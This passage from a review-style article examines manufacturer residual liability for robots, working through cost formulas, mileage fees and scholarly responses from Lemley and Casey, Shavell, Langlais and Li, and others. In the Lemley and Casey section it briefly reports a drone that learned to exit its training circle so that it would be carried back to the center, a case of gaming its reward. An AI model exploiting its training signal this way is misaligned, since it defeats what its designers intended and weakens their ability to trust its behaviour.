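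To work out what the manufacturer then does, Guerra and colleagues add its spending, *r*, to the usual formula for the cost of accidents. Ignoring the cost of the other parties' care, society's bill is

*r* + (*wz*/*r*) · *p* · *L*

As before, *w* and *z* are the activity levels of the operator and the victim, *p* is the probability of an accident and *L* is the loss. Dividing by *r* means that accidents become rarer as the manufacturer spends more on research. The first *r* is not multiplied by the amount of use, because safer software, once written, protects every later trip at no extra cost.

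Suppose, as an invented example, that use and care are fixed and *wzpL* is 100, in millions of dollars, so the expected cost of accidents is 100/*r*. If the manufacturer spends $5 million on safety research, accidents cost $20 million and the total is $25 million. Spending $10 million reduces the cost of accidents to $10 million and the total to $20 million. Spending $20 million reduces the cost of accidents to $5 million, but the total rises back to $25 million. The best choice is $10 million, the point at which one more dollar of research prevents one dollar of accident costs.

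A manufacturer that bears the residual loss pays for both research and accidents, so it spends $10 million on research, the amount that minimizes its own cost as well as the total. A manufacturer that bears none of the loss pays only for research and has no such reason to spend. If robots did twice as much work, accidents would cost 200/*r* and the best amount would rise to about $14 million, because the same research would protect twice as many trips.

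This result assumes that operators and victims take due care. In the model, the manufacturer pays nothing if the operator was careless, whereas the Miami jury in the Autopilot case divided the blame between the driver and Tesla. Guerra and colleagues would let ordinary product liability deal with malfunctions such as software bugs, so some claims of that kind could survive. But for design limitations, the manufacturer would have less reason to protect people from operators it knows to be careless. In the invented case, if half of the expected accident cost involved somebody's carelessness, the manufacturer would face expected liability of only 50/*r* and would spend about $7 million. The total cost to society would be about $21 million instead of $20 million, a modest loss that a different formula could make larger.

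#### Why safer robots should be cheaper

Operators have no reason to pay extra for a safer robot under this rule, because a careful operator isn't liable either way. Most also couldn't judge a robot's safety when buying it. Guerra and colleagues answer that buyers who care only about price will still end up with the safer robot, because a manufacturer of dangerous robots has to charge enough to cover its expected payments to victims.

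The conclusion is plausible, but one step in the mathematics doesn't support it. Guerra, Parisi and Pi set the price equal to "marginal cost", which they write as *wzpL*/*r*². That expression is the accident cost that one more dollar of research would save, not the cost of making another robot. It also keeps falling as research spending *r* rises, so a robot with $20 million of research behind it would have a lower price than one with $10 million, even though its total cost is higher. The argument works if the price covers the manufacturer's total cost, including research and liability, as they describe it elsewhere in the article. In the invented case, that total is lowest at $10 million.

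Robots already in use are harder to improve. The manufacturer remains liable for them, so it has a reason to send out free updates, lease its robots instead of selling them, or set a date after which they stop working. This incentive disappears if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. Guerra and colleagues suggest that courts could then treat using an obsolete robot as negligence, or that inspectors could take it out of service. Victims would still need someone solvent to pay them, so a bond would be useful.

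#### Too much use, and a fee to correct it

Like the careful van driver under negligence, a careful operator has no reason under this rule to cut back on use. Suppose the robots in the invented case travel 100 million miles, so the $10 million of accident costs comes to 10 cents a mile. The operator will still go ahead with a trip that is worth only 4 cents a mile to it after fuel and other costs.

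The manufacturer can correct this by charging a usage fee of 10 cents a mile. The operator then cancels the 4-cent trip and keeps those worth more than the risk they create. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to introduce such fees voluntarily, because a robot can easily record its mileage or number of operations. In their formula, the right fee also depends on how many potential victims are nearby, so a flat charge per mile would be too low in a crowded city and too high on an empty road.

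Passing the cost on does not remove the manufacturer's reason to invest in safety. A rival that spent only $5 million on research would need to charge 20 cents a mile to cover its liability, and operators would notice the higher price. Guerra and colleagues would not place the residual loss on operators, because operators would struggle to pass the right incentive back to the manufacturer. A manufacturer can measure how much a customer uses a robot, but a customer can't easily measure how good the robot's software is.

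A passenger in a robot taxi pays for the risk through the fare, but a pedestrian has no contract with anybody and so pays no such fee. Because the manufacturer will compensate them, careful pedestrians have no financial reason to spend less time on streets full of robots. Guerra and colleagues therefore call the rule **second-best**. It gets care, research and (with the fee) the operator's use right, but leaves the victim's activity level uncorrected. In their view, any rule leaves at least one such choice uncorrected, and they accept this one because they think manufacturers' research and operators' use matter more. That seems right for road accidents, since few people would walk more because they expected compensation for an injury.

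#### Evidence and the limits of the model

The rule also changes who has to investigate an accident. A careful victim gets paid whether or not the operator was careless, so the manufacturer, rather than the victim, gains from proving the operator's carelessness. Guerra and colleagues welcome this because manufacturers can build cameras and decision logs into their robots and are better placed than victims to read them. Victims would also be spared having to prove a defect, which Fernández Llorca and colleagues described as difficult. But under contributory or comparative negligence, a manufacturer can also gain by using records it designed and holds to show that the victim was careless. Guerra and colleagues do not discuss whether victims should have access to those records.

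Much of the argument depends on competition. A manufacturer with few rivals could charge more than the risk justifies, and buyers would have less choice of safer or cheaper machines. Guerra and colleagues list imperfect markets as a topic for later work, along with operators who dislike risk, courts that misjudge how careful people were, and programmers who work for a separate firm from the manufacturer.

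The model assumes a human operator. Without one, the manufacturer pays unless the victim was careless. If the victim's side is also automated, as when two self-driving cars collide, the manufacturer pays regardless. The model's central problem of coordinating three parties then largely disappears. Waymo is already close to this situation because it both develops the driving system and runs the taxis, so it would bear the residual loss whether the law placed that loss on manufacturers or operators.

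Guerra and colleagues say that nobody can yet observe the rule in practice, and they call their account of its effects "theoretical conjectures". Britain's law on automated vehicles is the closest to it, but insurers pay first, so owners bear the residual loss through their premiums unless the insurer can recover the money. Under the model, that gives British owners a reason to drive less and manufacturers a weaker reason to spend on research.

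## How legal scholars have used and disputed the paper

In the companion article, Guerra and colleagues single out three earlier works on liability for robots that look beyond product liability. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey wrote about remedies, Eric Talley about adapting negligence, and Steven Shavell about a new form of strict liability.

### Lemley and Casey on remedies

Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, ask what a court should order once a robot has done harm. They begin with a drone that engineers were training to fly toward the center of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, someone switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned that when it was near the edge, leaving the circle was the best way to reach the center. It was doing what its training rewarded, and no part of it was broken.

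Guerra and colleagues cite Lemley and Casey for the view that operators are often unwise to overrule a robot, and that robots will force lawyers to rethink existing doctrines. Lemley and Casey also doubt that it always makes sense to punish owners or designers who did nothing wrong, and they suggest relying more on no-fault compensation. Manufacturer residual liability is one way to provide such compensation.

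Lemley and Casey seem readier than Guerra and colleagues to find a defect. Their example is a self-driving car that fails to recognize a stop sign covered in graffiti, and they say its makers should have programmed it to recognize such a sign. Guerra and colleagues say that a car is not defective merely because its software lacks a fact about one slippery road. In both cases the designers did not prepare the car for a hazard it met, so a court would have to decide how common a hazard must be before they should have prepared the car for it.

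Lemley and Casey also describe a more direct way for liability to affect a robot. A programmer can forbid a car to run red lights, or can assign a penalty to running one, which the software weighs against other dangers, such as an oncoming truck. If that penalty reflects the damages the company expects to pay, the law influences every decision the car makes. In the companion article's model, liability makes robots safer only by changing how much the manufacturer spends on them.

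### Talley on keeping negligence

In *Automatorts* (2019), Talley, a law professor at Columbia, studies the period when self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. He finds that several familiar negligence-based rules, covering both people's precautions and product safety, can still produce efficient behavior. But some states would need substantial legal reforms, and every state would have to rethink what counts as fault, for people as well as machines. For example, a pedestrian who recognizes a driverless car might step in front of it, trusting it to brake, and courts would have to decide whether that was careless.

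Guerra and colleagues reply only briefly to Talley, saying that their rule is simpler and more practicable. They give a better reason later in the article, arguing that courts do not know how much safety research is worth doing and so could rarely find a manufacturer negligent for failing to invent a safer robot. Shavell makes the same point with an example similar to the slippery bend. He doubts that a court could sensibly decide whether a car's sensors should detect black ice. Under strict liability the court doesn't have to decide this, because the manufacturer compares the cost of better sensors with the damages they would save.

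That is a good argument against using negligence to govern research. It is a weaker argument that manufacturer residual liability is simple, because courts would still have to judge how careful the operator and the victim had been. In earlier work by Guerra and Pi, the efficient rule depended on how far the technology had developed, which is closer to Talley's concern with the transition.

### Shavell on paying the state

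Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines a future in which all vehicles drive themselves. Every accident in his model involves two of them. Suppose that travelers A and B collide and each loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000. What A bears depends on the rule:

| Rule | A's own loss | A pays | A receives | A's total cost |
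|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Each compensates the other | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Each pays the state | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

Ordinary strict liability therefore gives travelers no more reason to avoid crashes than no liability would. If another 1,000 miles of travel added a 1-in-1,000 chance of this crash, the extra miles would cost society $50 in expected losses but A only $25, so A would travel too much and spend too little on safety.

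Making manufacturers liable to the other car's occupants doesn't solve the problem. Manufacturers would recover the money through a mileage fee, but A would receive compensation, so a crash would still cost A $25,000. If manufacturers paid the state instead, A would pay the fee and bear the loss, so a crash would cost A the full $50,000.

Guerra and colleagues give two reasons for paying victims rather than the state. They argue that payment compensates victims, which they also regard as a matter of justice, and gives them a reason to sue. If the state kept the money, victims would gain nothing by suing, and manufacturers might escape liability.

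Shavell had anticipated both objections. He thinks people's own insurance can compensate them more cheaply than lawsuits can, and that the state would learn of crashes from the vehicles' electronic records. He concedes that the state would have to make reporting compulsory, because both parties to a crash would save money by hiding it. He is unsure about using the rule for other kinds of accident, partly for that reason.

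The two models cover different accidents, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Guerra and colleagues consider a robot that hurts a third party, such as a pedestrian. Shavell accepts that when one side suffers nearly all the harm, strict liability with a defense of contributory negligence may work tolerably well. The remaining weakness is that victims have too little reason to limit their own activity, and Guerra and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their rule.

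Shavell's arithmetic does count against manufacturer residual liability when two self-driving cars collide. Each manufacturer would pay for the loss in the other car, so each mileage fee would reflect only half the cost of the crash. The problem would not arise if one company had made both cars, because it would pay for both losses.

### Work that builds on the two articles

In *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Langlais and Li, economists at Paris Nanterre University, cite two papers by Guerra and colleagues. They describe one as being on the legal debate, which fits "Liability for Robots I", and the other as being on making the manufacturer bear the residual loss, which fits the companion article. They agree that the law has "blind spots" that can leave a victim with nothing, as if "a no-liability regime prevails".

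However, they write about *known* design limitations, whereas Guerra and colleagues define a design limitation by a circumstance nobody foresaw. A victim is more likely to prove a design defect when the manufacturer knew of the limitation.

They test a different part of the argument, the assumption that manufacturers compete. In their model, a single manufacturer sells robots that drive themselves in suitable conditions and leave the driving to a person in others. More research lets the robots drive themselves more often. The manufacturer maintains the robot for autonomous driving, and the user takes care when driving it. The law can apply strict liability or negligence to each of them, which gives four combinations.

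All four lead to efficient maintenance and care, but none reliably leads to the right amount of research. Langlais and Li show that the benefit to society from a little more research is

*Q* · [(1 − *v*) + (*H* − *M*)]

Here *Q* is the number of robots in use. The average user gets a benefit of *v* when driving the robot and 1 when it drives itself. *H* and *M* are the costs of accidents, including precautions, under human and autonomous driving. Research is worth more when more robots are in use, but a monopoly chooses how many to sell according to its profits. It may spend too little or too much on research.

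Langlais and Li find a solution only by combining strict liability for both parties, a regulator that controls output, and a monopoly that charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay. They don't test Guerra and colleagues' rule, manufacturer residual liability, and the victims in their model cannot take precautions. Still, their result gives a reason to doubt that the rule would produce the right research spending in a market with one dominant manufacturer.

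In *Liability or No Liability?*, Parisi (2023) cites both articles, keeps their premise that a design limitation is not a defect, and extends the rule beyond robots. Under his proposal, third-party residual liability, whoever controls an outside source of risk pays for accidents it causes when the people involved were careful. A toll-road company, for example, decides how well to maintain and light its road, and it would pass its expected payments on through tolls. Unlike pedestrians under the original rule, potential victims who use the road would also pay for the risk, so they would have a reason to use it less.

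The slippery bend shows a difficulty with this extension. The manufacturer could have improved the car's sensors, but the road's owner could also have drained the water. In the companion article, Guerra and colleagues say that only one party can bear the residual loss, but here two outside parties control the risk. Parisi refers readers to earlier work on dividing damages among several wrongdoers but does not work out such a case. The owner of a free public road also has no toll through which to pass on the cost.

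Guerra, Parisi and Pi, joined by Levi Seidel, bring their earlier work together in *Robotic Torts* (2024), a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*. They keep the same rule.

### The dispute over defects and negligence

Some legal scholars who cite Guerra and colleagues complain that economists compare strict liability with negligence but overlook the concept of defect, which lies between them. If courts infer a defect from almost any accident, product liability becomes close to strict liability. If they demand strong proof, it becomes close to negligence. Courts could also judge a self-driving car by its whole fleet's crash rate. Under that test, the pedestrian on the slippery bend might lose his case because the fleet was safe enough overall, even if engineers could easily have prevented his accident. Whether a design limitation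 is a defect therefore depends partly on which test courts choose.

Others worry that courts will find defects too easily. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate under specific physical conditions, so an airbag that does so has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt. But if a developer gives a self-driving car the goal "do not crash", every crash departs from what the developer intended. On that reading, manufacturers would be strictly liable whenever a safety measure failed, however well they had designed it.

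The companion article does little to rule out that reading. Guerra and colleagues say that a malfunction can involve "unintended behavior" and that a design limitation involves "undesired" behavior, and a crash is both. They would probably worry less about the result, though, because their own rule makes the manufacturer pay for accidents that good design didn't prevent.

One proposed correction is to ask whether the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect after adequate warnings. This test suits a buyer who has read the manual but not a pedestrian, who has usually received no warning.

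Several works from 2026 address the same questions, although their abstracts do not mention Guerra and colleagues. In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) opposes strict liability for all AI harms, arguing that negligence and product liability have long adapted to new technologies. He points out that an AI treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. Guerra and colleagues could answer that their rule already reflects this difference, since a treadmill's manufacturer would pay for fewer injuries.

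Henderson's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that no theory of tort law could justify strict liability for AI alone. Under manufacturer residual liability, a pedestrian hit by a careful human driver might receive nothing, while one hit in the same way by a self-driving car would receive full compensation. Parisi's extension would reduce this difference, because a toll-road company could owe compensation whether a human or a machine was driving. Henderson also accepts that existing law would leave some people uncompensated, and expects insurance to help most of them. He therefore disagrees with Guerra and colleagues more about how to address this gap than about whether it exists.

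Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argue that courts can often handle AI cases without understanding how the AI reaches decisions, by asking whether the company behaved reasonably or whether the design was defective. That helps victims who can't find out how the AI reached its decision, but not those hurt by a danger that no reasonable design would have avoided.

They also want different rules for different uses of AI and different kinds of harm. Guerra and colleagues already accept some variation in the rules, since they leave fully autonomous robots out of their model and suggest that ordinary product liability could cover malfunctions.

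In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. He would let a victim reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model had behaved much like a criminal or had clearly fallen short of legitimate safety expectations. He prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

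This last point matters for robots that are safer than humans. In the delivery van example, a careful human driver imposed a residual loss of $1 a trip and paid none of it. Suppose a self-driving van cut that loss to 20 cents. Under manufacturer residual liability, the bakery would pay the 20 cents through the van's price or fees, so on this count the safer van would cost it more than one with a human driver. Guerra and colleagues end the first article by listing other ways to encourage automation, including tax breaks, prizes and insurance discounts. Their rule may need such incentives while human drivers are still liable only for negligence.

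Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), would go further than Guerra and colleagues by making manufacturers and the companies that deploy AI pay for all physical injuries arising from its use, regardless of fault. He models the scheme on workers' compensation, with fixed schedules of benefits, decisions by an agency and no separate tort claims under state law. Both proposals would compensate the pedestrian on the slippery bend, but only Logue's would still compensate him if he had run into the road without looking.

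Logue thinks the threat of bearing a loss does little to change consumers' behavior. Health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, so people have little financial reason to avoid them. If he is right, making careless victims bear their own losses would change behavior less than Guerra and colleagues expect. Shavell's scheme would have the same problem, because it relies on travelers bearing their own losses, yet Shavell expects insurance to cover those losses.

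Logue would not apply no-fault liability to financial advice, because a falling market can hurt every client at once and no insurer could spread that risk. Guerra and colleagues mention robots that trade stocks, but their rule does not treat financial losses separately.

### Where jurors put the blame

Manufacturer residual liability also depends on courts correctly judging whether people took enough care. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how Americans assign fault when AI is involved. They recruited 199 people online as mock jurors and asked each to judge two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data.

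The mock jurors first divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. 36% of the jurors put some blame on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated the shift, the jurors moved some of that blame to the victim or the user.

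In the last round, some participants learned about rules with a threshold at which a small change in fault could greatly change who pays, and a calculator showed them the effect of their answers. They rarely moved the blame across that threshold.

These cases involved generative AI, not physical robots, and the participants did not deliberate as a jury would. But a similar shift could cost a victim all his compensation under manufacturer residual liability, because every version of the rule leaves a careless victim with the whole loss if the operator was careful. Suppose jurors who would have blamed the car instead find the pedestrian with the $80,000 injury 10% at fault. He would receive nothing, whereas ordinary comparative negligence would reduce his compensation by only $8,000 if a solvent defendant was responsible for the rest. Guerra and colleagues could change their rule to reduce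 a careless victim's compensation in proportion to fault, but they would then have to rework their proof, which assumes that the only careless party bears the entire loss.
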